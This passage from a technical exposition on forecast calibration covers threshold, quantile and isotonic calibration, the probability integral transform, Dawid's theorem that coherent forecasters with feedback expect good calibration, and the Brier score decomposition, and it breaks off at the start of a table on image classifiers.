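Forecasters often start from the probability instead of the threshold. The *α-quantile* of a forecast is the lowest value t for which F(t) is at least α. A 0.9-quantile of 24 °C means that the forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to a temperature of 24 °C or less. *Quantile calibration* groups the days by this value. Writing q for the α-quantile,

P(Y < q | q) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ q | q) for all α between 0 and 1.

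There are two inequalities because a forecast may give a single value positive probability, as rainfall forecasts do for zero. When no single value has positive probability, they reduce to requiring that Y be at most q with frequency α.

If F is continuous and strictly increasing, the days with F(24 °C) = 0.9 are exactly the days with a 0.9-quantile of 24 °C, so threshold calibration and quantile calibration require the same frequency on those days. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use this argument to prove that the two properties are equivalent if all the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range of values, and the forecaster chooses from a finite or countably infinite list of distributions. They suspect that the restriction to a list is unnecessary, but have not proved it.

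When forecasts put positive probability on single values, neither threshold calibration nor quantile calibration implies the other. The forecaster in the 100-day record is threshold calibrated but not quantile calibrated. The 0.5-quantile is 1 for forecast A and 2 for B and C. The outcome was at or below it on 30 days after A, 6 after B and 10 after C. That is 46 days in 100, and quantile calibration requires at least 50.

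In the other direction, quantile calibration does not even guarantee marginal calibration. For a yes-or-no event, it is the same as the weaker condition at each cutoff from the previous section. A forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.4 on half of days and 0.6 on the other half, with rain on 10 percent of the 0.4 days and 70 percent of the 0.6 days. These forecasts meet that condition for every α, but they average 0.5 while it rains on only 40 percent of days.

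### The probability integral transform

The most common check on forecast distributions uses the *probability integral transform*, or PIT, instead of these groups. The PIT is the value of F at the actual outcome, F(Y). If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to a temperature of 22 °C or less, and the temperature turns out to be 22 °C, the PIT value is 0.8. If F jumps at the outcome because the forecast gave that exact value a positive probability, statisticians draw the PIT value at random from the range of the jump.

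If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the PIT values are uniformly distributed, so a tenth of them lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. When the forecast distributions are continuous, uniform PIT values also mean that the interval between any two forecast quantiles contains the outcome as often as it should. The interval from the 0.125-quantile to the 0.875-quantile, for instance, contains it 75 percent of the time, as Dawid required of the 75 percent intervals for Denver. Gneiting and Resin trace the use of the PIT to a 1984 paper by Dawid, and its popularity to 1998 work by Diebold and colleagues.

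Forecasts with a uniform PIT can still be poor. Gneiting and Resin describe an "unfocused" forecaster who knows each day's expected temperature, around which the actual temperature varies with a variance of 1. The forecaster gives half the weight to this correct distribution and half to a copy shifted by a fixed amount, up or down at random. The errors on days with upward shifts offset those on days with downward shifts, so the PIT values are exactly uniform, but the forecasts are too spread out. If the expected temperature itself has a variance of 1 and the shift is 1.5, the average forecast distribution has a variance of 3.125, while the actual temperatures have a variance of 2. The unfocused forecaster is therefore not marginally calibrated. Conversely, marginal calibration does not guarantee a uniform PIT. If temperatures never repeat exactly, a forecaster who announces a random past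 day's temperature as certain is marginally calibrated, but the PIT values are all 0 or 1.

A forecaster can pass both checks and still be miscalibrated at a threshold. In another of their examples, Gneiting and Resin use the distributions A, B and C equally often, but spread each probability evenly over an interval, either 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 3. Outcomes fall in these intervals with frequencies of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after A, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 after B, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 after C. The forecaster is marginally calibrated and has uniform PIT values, but forecast A gives a probability of 0.625 to an outcome below 1.5, and the frequency is 0.55. The example confirmed a conjecture from 2013 that full calibration is stronger than these two properties combined.

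Threshold and quantile calibration together do not guarantee a uniform PIT either. Gneiting and Resin show this with a close variant of the 100-day record, in which the three forecasts are equally common and the frequencies after B are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The forecaster is then calibrated in both senses, but only 45 percent of the PIT values are at or below 0.5.

### Isotonic calibration

Threshold calibration did not detect the errors in the 100-day record because it averages over all forecasts that share a value of F(t). A stricter property allows averaging only where the outcomes contradict the order of the forecasts. One forecast is higher than another if its F(t) is no larger at any threshold, which means it gives at least as much probability to exceeding each threshold. By this definition, C is higher than B, and B is higher than A. We expect higher outcomes after higher forecasts, so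 the frequency of "at most 2" should fall or stay the same from A to B to C.

The actual frequencies are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The last two are in the wrong order, so *isotonic regression*, the standard way of fitting an ordered sequence, replaces both with their average of 0.4 (16 days in 40). The result is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A forecaster is *isotonically calibrated* if this procedure returns F(t) at every threshold. This forecaster announced 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so it is not isotonically calibrated.

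Arnold and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic conditional laws*, define isotonic calibration for forecasts in general and prove that full calibration implies it and that it implies both threshold and quantile calibration. It is weaker than full calibration because some errors contradict the order of the forecasts. In their example, two equally common forecasts are identical up to the value 2 and differ only above it. Low outcomes are in fact more frequent after the forecast that is higher overall, so isotonic regression averages the two frequencies. The averages equal the forecast probabilities, so the forecaster passes although both distributions are wrong. For yes-or-no events, isotonic calibration is the same as full calibration.

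Arnold and Ziegel also write that threshold and quantile calibration together imply "probabilistic calibration", the usual name for a uniform PIT. If they mean the term that way, their claim conflicts with the example in which 45 percent of PIT values are at or below 0.5. According to later work, the same argument establishes a somewhat weaker property, which seems to be the right reading.

Isotonic calibration is used in practice because full calibration of distributions is nearly impossible to measure. In most records no two forecast distributions are identical, so grouping days by their forecast distribution leaves one day in each group. Correcting a forecast to match the outcomes in its group would then put all the probability on the temperature that occurred. The corrected forecasts would be perfect, and every shortfall in the original ones would count as miscalibration, however good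 they were. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, reject an earlier measure for this reason and use the distance from isotonic calibration instead.

Isotonic distributional regression, the method for which Henzi and colleagues defined threshold calibration, also uses this averaging to produce forecasts. To turn a single-valued prediction, such as a wind speed from a weather model, into a distribution, a statistician applies isotonic regression to past outcomes at every threshold. Henzi and colleagues prove that these distributions are threshold calibrated on the data used to fit them. The proof does not extend to new data or to the PIT.

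Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that this matters in practice. They applied isotonic distributional regression to three-day wind forecasts from an AI weather model at each point of a global grid, using four years of data, and tested the distributions on a fifth year. The PIT values looked close to uniform in a histogram with 17 bars, but a histogram with 100 bars showed tall spikes at 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4. The spikes arise because the method averages over pools of past cases, so each fitted probability is a share of a pool. Any pool of even size can give exactly 1/2, while 1/3 requires a pool size divisible by three. Earlier studies had reported good calibration for the method, probably because they used histograms with 10 to 20 bars.

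Smoothing the distributions removed the spikes but caused other departures from uniformity. The smoothing hardly affected the overall quality of the wind forecasts. Their continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for "at most t" over all thresholds t, went from 0.4397 to 0.4395.

### Which properties imply which

The next table shows how these properties are related. The third column applies to distributions that are continuous, strictly increasing over the same range, and chosen from a countable list. Under these conditions, threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent.

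| Property | Always implies | Also implies under the extra conditions | Does not imply even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | all the others | – | – |
| Isotonic calibration | threshold, quantile and marginal calibration | uniform PIT | full calibration |
| Threshold calibration | marginal calibration | quantile calibration, uniform PIT | full calibration |
| Quantile calibration | none of the others | threshold and marginal calibration, uniform PIT | full calibration |
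| Uniform PIT | none of the others | none of the others | marginal calibration |
| Marginal calibration | none of the others | none of the others | uniform PIT |

Yes-or-no events are an exception, because a uniform PIT is then equivalent to full calibration. The table does not cover a stricter version of quantile calibration, which takes into account the whole range of possible quantiles when F is flat at the level α. Gneiting and Resin conjecture that this version implies threshold calibration without extra conditions.

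### Another property called threshold calibration

Sahoo and colleagues use the same name for a different property. They wanted forecasts that let people work out in advance the loss from their decisions. In their hospital example, empty beds and overbooked beds both cost money. The administrators can use the forecasts alone to calculate the average loss they should expect from a rule such as "schedule a new patient if F(3 days), for a current patient's stay, is at least 0.7". The absolute difference between this predicted loss and the actual average loss is the *reliability gap*.

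The property that Sahoo and colleagues define is

P(F(Y) ≤ c | F(t) ≤ α) = c for all t, α and c.

For every threshold t and cutoff α, the PIT values must be uniform among the cases where F(t) is at most α, as well as overall. They are then uniform among the remaining cases too, so the forecasts are right in this sense both when the hospital acts and when it doesn't. Gneiting and Resin renamed this property *strong threshold calibration*. It is weaker than full calibration, and under their extra conditions it implies the threshold calibration of Henzi and colleagues.

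Sahoo and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a forecaster is threshold calibrated exactly when the reliability gap is zero for every combination of a rule that compares some F(t) with a cutoff and a loss that depends on the action and on whether the outcome exceeds some threshold. This holds because such a loss depends only on how often each kind of mistake occurs, and the forecasts predict those frequencies correctly.

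The weaker property would be enough for the hospital, because its rule and its loss both use a threshold of three days. The predicted loss is right, whatever the costs, if the average of F(3 days) equals the frequency of stays that short, both among the cases where the hospital acts and among the others. If this holds at every cutoff, the forecasts have both cutoff calibration and mean calibration for the event "leaves within three days", and so full calibration for that event. Requiring full calibration at every threshold gives the definition of Henzi and colleagues. The stronger property can be necessary only for people who act on one threshold and bear losses that depend on another.

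Sahoo and colleagues also provide an algorithm that corrects existing forecasts:

1. Find the threshold t and cutoff α at which the PIT values in the two groups, F(t) ≤ α and F(t) > α, are furthest from uniform.
2. Recalibrate the forecasts in each group separately, using isotonic regression, so that its PIT values become uniform.
3. Repeat until the largest remaining error is at most ε, a tolerance chosen in advance.

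Each round reduces the distance between the forecasts and the true distributions by at least ε², on a measure that cannot fall below zero. The number of rounds is therefore at most proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε can quadruple it. With limited data, the guarantee covers only the cases used for the correction, so performance on new cases has to be tested experimentally.

The experiments tested the algorithm on hospital stays, household wealth predicted from satellite images, and four standard benchmark datasets. Each experiment simulated 2,500 decision makers, one for each combination of 50 thresholds and 50 ratios between the losses from the two kinds of mistake, and was repeated six times. The algorithm reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives did, while the actual losses stayed about the same or fell. Making the PIT uniform only overall was less dependable,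 and on a protein benchmark it increased the gap at some thresholds.

Aiming for full calibration worked when the forecasts were normal distributions, but when they were more flexible mixtures, it made both the gap and the losses larger than with no correction. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few cases had similar forecasts for the correction to carry over to new data. The same scarcity makes full calibration hard to measure.

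Decisions can be poor even when the reliability gap is small. As Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, forecasting the same overall distribution of stays for every patient gives a gap of zero. A hospital relying on those forecasts would know precisely what losses to expect, but the losses could still be large. The theorem also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, which may be false if a hospital discharges patients sooner when it needs the beds.

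Some recent work has a narrower aim. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* deals with one threshold, fixed before any correction begins, and explicitly leaves aside calibration at several thresholds. It separates each forecast into the probability 1 − F(t) of exceeding the threshold and the distribution of the outcome if it does. For the second part it uses a PIT restricted to the cases above the threshold,

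(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If F(t) is 0.9 and the outcome falls where F is 0.95, this value is 0.5, halfway through the forecast's upper tail. An ordinary PIT histogram with ten bars would put all outcomes above t in the last bar, so it would not show whether the forecaster got the size of the extremes right.

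## Why a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated

The main theorem of Dawid's 1982 paper shows that coherent forecasters who learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. This certainty follows only from the consistency of their beliefs, and consistent beliefs can be wrong. Kadane gives the example of a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on exactly the odd-numbered days. This person is certain of being well calibrated, but will probably make a wrong forecast within a week.

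### The set-up

The days come in order. Each evening the forecaster knows everything they knew the evening before, plus whatever they have learned since, including whether it rained. They may also know about air pressure, the output of a computer model or anything else. Their beliefs form a single joint probability distribution, Π (capital pi), over everything they could ever observe. The forecast probability for day i is the conditional probability

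pᵢ = Π(rain on day i | everything known on the evening of day i − 1).

Π therefore determines in advance how the forecaster will respond to any evidence. Suppose that for the first two days Π gives probability 0.2 to rain on both, 0.1 to rain on the first only, 0.2 to rain on the second only and 0.5 to no rain at all. The forecast for the first day is then 0.3. If the forecaster learns only whether it rained that day, the forecast for the second day is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, after rain and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, after a dry day.

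No real forecaster has such a distribution in full. In his comment on Dawid's paper, Kadane objected that people cannot even list what they might know on some future day, since the list would have to include meteorological theories nobody has yet proposed. He added that assuming information only ever grows amounts to assuming a perfect memory. He did not criticize the theorem itself, which makes no further assumptions about Π. The forecaster can use a statistical model, long experience or hunches, as long as the resulting probabilities are coherent.

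### Temperatures and the forecaster's own medians

The simplest case of the theorem comes from an unpublished 1962 seminar paper by J. W. Pratt. Each evening the forecaster states a median for the next day's highest temperature, a value that the temperature has a probability of 1/2 of exceeding. A day is "high" if its highest temperature exceeds the stated median.

The probability of a high day is 1/2 by the definition of a median, given everything the forecaster knows the evening before, including which earlier days were high. So the first day is high with probability 1/2, and the second is high with probability 1/2 whether or not the first was. Both are therefore high with probability 1/4. Likewise, any particular sequence of high and low results over n days has probability (1/2)ⁿ, the same as for n tosses of a fair coin.

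The temperatures need not be independent, as long as whether each one falls above or below the forecaster's median behaves like tosses of a fair coin. In a heatwave, one hot day makes another more likely, but the forecaster raises the median accordingly.

Suppose 80 of the first 100 days were high. A fair coin gives 80 or more heads in 100 tosses about once in 1.8 billion attempts, so an onlooker would conclude that the medians had been too low. The forecaster may already have raised them, because Π can take the record into account. But after any such adjustment, the forecaster still assigns a probability of 1/2 to the next value exceeding its median, and expects the same of every later one. Dawid concludes that coherent forecasters in this position must dismiss the possibility that they are miscalibrated, however strong the evidence, and he found this troubling for the theory of coherence.

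### Admissible selections and the theorem

Pratt's argument needs the same probability every day. Dawid's theorem allows the forecasts to vary, and lets a tester choose which days to count.

An *admissible selection* is a rule that puts a day into a test set using only what was known before that day's outcome. The tester can choose every day, every Sunday, days with a forecast above 0.6, days after a rainy day, or days that follow three bad forecasts in a row. The tester can also decide about each day the evening before, on any grounds, instead of fixing the list in advance.

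Let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if not, let sᵢ be 1 if the tester selects day i and 0 if not, and let Nₖ be the number of days selected up to day k. The difference between the observed frequency and the average forecast on those days is

Gₖ = (1/Nₖ) × [s₁(Y₁ − p₁) + s₂(Y₂ − p₂) + … + sₖ(Yₖ − pₖ)].

By the theorem, for any admissible selection, with Π-probability one, if Nₖ grows without limit then Gₖ tends to 0. The difference between the observed frequency and the average forecast then vanishes in the limit, even if neither converges on its own.

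"With Π-probability one" means that the forecaster gives the exceptions a total probability of zero, not that they are impossible. For example, someone who forecasts 0.5 every day and regards the days as independent gives probability zero to rain every day for ever, although that sequence is possible and would keep Gₖ at 0.5.

*Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) describes how Richard von Mises used selections of this kind in the frequency theory of probability. He required a random sequence of coin tosses to have the same limiting frequency of heads in every subsequence picked by a "place-selection rule", which may look at earlier tosses but not at the toss in question. Dawid's theorem uses the same kind of rule, but allows the probability to be different every day and to depend on everything that happened before.

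We must select days without using their outcomes, because otherwise almost any forecaster would fail. If we select only the dry days from the 400 in the first table, we get 200 days with an average forecast of 0.42 and an observed rain frequency of 0. People unintentionally select this way when they judge a forecaster by the storms that nobody expected, since those days were chosen partly because it rained.

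Information the forecaster didn't have can cause the same problem. Suppose the tester has a barometer but the forecaster doesn't, and the tester selects the days on which the pressure has dropped sharply. It will probably rain more often on these days than the forecasts imply. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because it deals only with Π-probabilities conditional on the forecaster's own knowledge.

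### The proof

The ordinary law of large numbers for independent events is not enough here, because rain on one day may affect the probability of rain on the next and may also affect which days the tester selects. Dawid adapts a proof from William Feller's probability textbook that needs only one fact about the forecast errors Yᵢ − pᵢ. Given everything known the evening before, the expected error is zero:

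pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × (0 − pᵢ) = 0.

The error on the first day in the test set gets a weight of 1, the error on the second 1/2, the error on the third 1/3, and so on. Days outside the test set get a weight of 0, and Uₖ is the sum of the weighted errors up to day k. The tester decides the evening before whether a day is in the test set, so the day's weight is known by then. Multiplying an error by a known weight leaves its expected value at zero, so on any evening the expected value of the next day's U equals its current value. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*.

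A gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets is also a martingale, and Uₖ can be interpreted as the winnings from such bets. In Dawid's 2004 account, a person who gives rain a probability of pᵢ should consider it fair to buy or sell any number of tickets worth Yᵢ at a price of pᵢ each. The buyer may also vary the quantity based on earlier results. Uₖ is what someone wins by buying one ticket on the first selected day, half a ticket on the second, a third of a ticket on the third, and so on.

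The next step is to show that these winnings cannot vary too much. When the forecaster makes a forecast, the earlier errors are already known, and the new one has an expected value of zero whatever they were. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of Uₖ is the sum of the variances of its terms. The variance of a single error, given what was known beforehand, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4. The squared weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never exceeds π²/6, where π is the ordinary number 3.14159…. Together these give

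E[Uₖ²] ≤ (1/4) × (π²/6) = π²/24,

or about 0.41, however long the record is. (The average E here is the one that Π gives.)

By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale whose mean square stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite value with probability one. So Uₖ converges with Π-probability one.

It remains to get from the weighted sum to the plain average. Write xₙ for the error on the nth selected day and Tₙ for x₁ + x₂/2 + … + xₙ/n, which is the value of U after that day, with T₀ = 0. Since xₙ = n(Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁), a little rearranging gives

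(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n = Tₙ − (T₀ + T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁)/n.

If Tₙ converges, the average of the earlier values of T converges to the same number, so the difference between Tₙ and that average tends to 0. This is a case of Kronecker's lemma. This difference equals Gₖ, the average error over the selected days, so the gap between the observed frequency and the average forecast tends to 0. The argument needs infinitely many selected days, because with finitely many the average error stops changing and need not be 0.

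The proof fails for an inadmissible selection, where the tester looks at the outcome first, because the weight then depends on the outcome and can't be taken outside the expectation of the error. If the tester selects only dry days, for example, the weighted error is −pᵢ on a dry day and zero on a rainy one. Its expected value is negative unless pᵢ is 0 or 1, so the sum is not a martingale.

The same method shows how fast the gap closes if we use weights 1/n^(1−α) instead of 1/n. The squares of these weights still have a finite sum when α is less than 1/2, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Nₖ^α × Gₖ therefore tends to 0 for every α below 1/2, so the gap shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of selected days. It cannot shrink faster in general. For a fair coin and a constant forecast of 0.5, the gap after n tosses has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so √n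 times the gap has a standard deviation of 1/2 for every n.

After a finite number n of selected days, the gap has an expected value of zero under Π and, by the variance calculation, a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000.

Dawid notes that the theorem also holds when Yᵢ is any quantity, such as a temperature, rather than a yes-or-no event. The forecast pᵢ is then replaced by the expected value of Yᵢ under Π, and the variance of Yᵢ given the previous evening's information must stay below some fixed limit. Under these conditions, a coherent forecaster who announces an expected temperature every day is certain that the announced and actual temperatures will agree on average over any infinite admissible selection.

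### From the theorem to calibration at every level

To obtain the property that defines a well-calibrated forecaster, we select the days whose forecasts fall in one of Dawid's windows around a level ω. This selection is admissible because the forecaster announces each forecast the evening before. If infinitely many days are selected, then by the theorem the difference between the observed frequency and the average forecast on those days tends to zero. The average always lies in the window, so if the windows shrink to ω, both the average and the frequency tend to ω.

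The forecaster can be sure of passing at many levels at once. Failing any one test has Π-probability zero, and so does failing at least one test in a list, even an infinite list, provided its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The windows whose centre and tolerance are both fractions form such a list, and they include arbitrarily narrow windows around every level.

So if the forecaster of the 400 days is coherent and learns the outcomes, they gave probability zero to rain continuing to follow 30 percent of their 0.2 forecasts. The same argument gives the coarser grades of calibration when we select every day, or every day with a forecast above some cutoff.

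The same theorem covers interval forecasts, because the forecaster chooses each day's interval before learning the outcome. As with the medians, someone who gives 75 percent intervals must regard each day's result as an independent coin toss, here with a 75 percent chance that the interval contains the temperature. They must expect this to happen on 75 percent of winter days, and on 75 percent of the days that follow a miss.

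### A rule that passes the plain test too easily

Dawid gives an example of a forecaster who passes the test at every level for almost any weather, even though the forecasts ignore an obvious pattern. This forecaster believes that rain falls independently each day with the same probability θ (theta), which is unknown, and considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. If it has rained on r of the first n days, the forecast probability for the next day is

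(r + 1)/(n + 2).

The forecast starts at 1/2. If the first day is rainy it rises to 2/3, and if the first day is dry it falls to 1/3. With 3 rainy days in the first 10 it is 4/12, or 0.333, and with 300 in the first 1,000 it is 301/1,002, or 0.3004. As the number of days grows, the forecast gets closer to the frequency of rain so far.

Suppose that this frequency settles down to some value λ. The forecasts then settle down to λ too. Around any other level ω, a narrow enough window contains only finitely many forecasts, so the definition is met there automatically. A window around λ contains every forecast from some day on, so the observed frequency in it also settles down to λ, matching the forecasts. The forecaster is therefore well calibrated, and the argument doesn't assume that the days are independent. Calibration could fail only for a sequence without a stable frequency, such as one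 with alternating wet and dry spells, each ten times as long as everything before it.

Now imagine a town where it rains on 65 percent of days that follow a rainy day and 15 percent of days that follow a dry one. Overall it rains on 30 percent of days, so after a few years the forecaster gives a probability of rain very close to 0.3 every evening. The table shows 1,000 typical days.

| Days selected | Number | Average forecast | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
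|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.30 |
| After a rainy day | 300 | 0.3 | 195 | 0.65 |
| After a dry day | 700 | 0.3 | 105 | 0.15 |

Selecting the days after a rainy day is admissible, since everyone knows by the evening whether it has rained. Because the forecaster believes the days are independent, he is certain that the frequency of rain on the selected days will be the same as on all days. It is actually more than twice as high. Dawid's later article gives an extreme example, in which the forecast is always 0.5 and the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. The overall frequency of 1s matches the forecast, but the frequency immediately after a 1 is zero.

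Neither case contradicts the theorem. Π gives probability zero to weather in which rain is persistently more common after rain, and the theorem guarantees nothing if such weather occurs. The table does show that the forecaster's beliefs about the town were wrong, which the test at each level could not reveal.

The forecaster's certainty of being well calibrated is sometimes justified. Dawid supposes, for the sake of argument, that the weather follows some objective probability distribution, and that the forecaster's model includes it among its possibilities. If the prior rules out none of these possibilities, and enough data would identify the right one, then under weak conditions the forecasts come to approximate the objective probabilities. The forecaster will then be well calibrated with probability one under the objective distribution, and not merely under Π. This holds for the (r + 1)/(n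 + 2) forecaster in a town where the days are independent with a constant chance of rain. If calibration fails on some admissible selection, the whole model is therefore at fault, and adjusting the prior will not fix it.

### Forecasting with and without feedback

Everything so far depends on *feedback*: the forecaster learns the outcomes of earlier events before making the next forecast. Dawid contrasts this daily forecaster with one who writes down forecasts for the whole coming year on 31 December, before learning any of that year's outcomes.

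Suppose this second forecaster has the same beliefs as the one in the last example, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and has to hand in forecasts for an unlimited number of days at once. Every forecast will be 1/2, because that is the average of θ. But the long-run frequency of rain will be θ itself. The probability that it falls within 0.1 of the forecast is only 0.2, and the probability that it equals 1/2 exactly is zero. Without feedback, the forecaster is therefore certain of not being well calibrated, even though the same Π makes the daily forecaster certain of good calibration.

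The proof fails for this forecaster because the errors are correlated. A rainy day is evidence that θ is high, which makes an error in the same direction more likely on each of the other days (the correlation between any two errors is 1/3). The daily forecaster doesn't know θ either, but uses the earlier errors to update their estimate of it before each new forecast.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems on this question and gives the general condition for events that the forecaster considers *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of any pattern of outcomes depends on how many of the events happen and not on which ones. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated on such events if and only if they regard the events as all independent.

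Bruno de Finetti, the Italian founder of the theory of coherence, proved that anyone who considers an unlimited sequence of events exchangeable has the same beliefs as someone who thinks the events are independent with a common unknown probability θ and has some distribution for θ. The long-run frequency will be θ, and the forecast for each event, made without feedback, is the mean of that distribution. The person can be certain that the two are equal only if they are certain of the value of θ. In that case, one event reveals nothing about another, so the person considers the events independent.

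This condition is hard to meet for people who doubt their own judgement. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argues that anyone unsure of their own calibration will never see two events as independent. If the same person estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, an error in one estimate may be a sign of an error in the other, even though the two quantities are unrelated.

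For example, suppose someone gives medians for a long list of such quantities and suspects a bias without knowing its direction. They think it equally likely that 70 percent or 30 percent of the true values will exceed their medians. Each value then exceeds its median with probability 1/2, so the medians are coherent. But the probability that two given values both exceed their medians is (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29, whereas independence would require 0.25.

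If this person learns that the first value did exceed its median, the probability that the second does so rises to 0.29/0.5, or 0.58. Their original number for the second quantity is then no longer their median, and to be coherent they would have to raise it until the probability of exceeding it was 1/2 again. With feedback, the person adjusts each new forecast for any bias they suspect, so they have no remaining doubt about their calibration. Dawid therefore concludes that Harrison's self-doubting person is coherent when answering a list of questions all at once but cannot be coherent when forecasting day by day.

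The condition also affects how to interpret experiments in which people state their confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions. Participants who get no feedback and don't regard the questions as independent may be coherent without expecting to be well calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein note that earlier research had not tested for independence, though they speculate that its findings of widespread overconfidence are still valid.

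Feedback matters even for some results that do not rely on the forecaster's own Π. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, compares an idealized predictor that sees each outcome before the next forecast with "logical inductors", theoretical forecasters that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. For the idealized predictor, a weighted average of the errors converges to zero on every sequence if the total weight grows without limit. For logical inductors, one theorem shows only that such an average keeps returning close to zero, and a separate theorem proves convergence under a condition on feedback.

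Feedback plays a purely logical role in the theorem, where it determines what a coherent forecaster has to believe. Whether it helps people become well calibrated in practice is a separate, psychological question. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, recommend prompt, unambiguous feedback and clear incentives to be candid about uncertainty as part of the best way to get well-calibrated judgements from people, but they consider it an empirical question whether such efforts succeed.

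## What full calibration misses, and Dawid's stronger tests

Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. One forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day. Another gives 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days. Both are fully calibrated, because it rains on half of the days with a forecast of 50 percent, all of the days with a forecast of 100 percent and none of the days with a forecast of 0 percent. But only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

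Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use this example to distinguish two parts of forecasting, sorting days into groups and labeling the groups. Days given the same forecast form a group, and that forecast is the group's label. Calibration concerns only the labels. The constant forecaster puts every day in one group and labels it correctly. Someone who said 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days would separate the wet days from the dry ones but label both groups wrongly. These forecasts are more useful, because anyone who keeps a record can correct the labels, but relabeling a single group can't separate its wet days from its dry ones.

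### The Brier score in three terms

The Brier score depends on both the sorting and the labels. Take all the days with forecast v, and let f be the observed frequency of rain on them. The squared error is (1 − v)² on the rainy days and v² on the others, so the average for the group is

f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v² = (v − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term (v − f)² is zero if the label is correct. f(1 − f) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which does not depend on the label. It is zero only if all the days in the group turned out the same way.

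In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score further, using the overall frequency of rain, written ō. The variances within the groups average ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (f − ō)². Therefore

Brier score = average of (v − f)² − average of (f − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

These are the calibration term, the *resolution* and the *uncertainty*. The averages are over days, so each group counts in proportion to its size. The resolution lowers the score, and it is large when the frequency of rain differs greatly between groups. The uncertainty depends only on the weather.

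Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simpler way to get the same three numbers, using the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts. The first set is the original forecasts, the second replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, and the third is a constant forecast of ō. The calibration term is the first score minus the second, the resolution is the third minus the second, and the uncertainty is the third.

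In the 400-day record, every forecast is 0.1 away from the observed frequency, so the calibration term is 0.01. The frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 are both 0.2 away from the overall frequency of 0.5, so the resolution is 0.04. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22, as before. Correcting all four labels would reduce it only to 0.21.

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
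|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400-day record | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Alternating weather, always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alternating weather, 1 and 0, always right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alternating weather, 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Alternating weather, 0 and 1, always wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The forecaster who says 75 and 25 percent is miscalibrated but has a quarter of the constant forecaster's score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, as the last row shows. A forecaster who is wrong every day still separates wet days from dry ones perfectly and therefore has the highest possible resolution, so the whole penalty comes from the calibration term.

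### Calibration from the base rate alone

A forecaster who knows how often it rains can be fully calibrated by forecasting that frequency, the *base rate*, every day. The calibration and resolution terms of the Brier score are then both zero, so the score equals the uncertainty term. Dawid acknowledged in 1982 that this method can achieve calibration, so he described calibration as a minimal requirement that does not by itself make forecasts good.

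In the town from the previous section, it rains on 65 percent of days after a rainy day, 15 percent of days after a dry one, and 30 percent of days overall. A forecaster who always says 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.21. One who says 0.65 after a rainy day and 0.15 after a dry one is equally well calibrated but scores 0.1575, and the difference of 0.0525 is entirely due to higher resolution.

Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy a benchmark. He applied the same decomposition to the continuous ranked probability score, which is in degrees, for 27 years of forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe. The resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. European summers were getting warmer over the period, so the previous summer's temperature already contained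 almost half of the information that the forecasts seemed to add.

Judging forecasts by the calibration term alone can also reward harmful changes. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a 2022 study in which Gupta and Ramdas compared ways of correcting image classifiers' probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas had measured only calibration error, and had found a version of histogram binning best. This method sorts the forecasts for each class of image into bins and replaces every forecast in a bin with the observed frequency there. The next table gives Resin's averages over seven classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, with the scores multiplied by 100.

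| Forecasts | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Images classified correctly |
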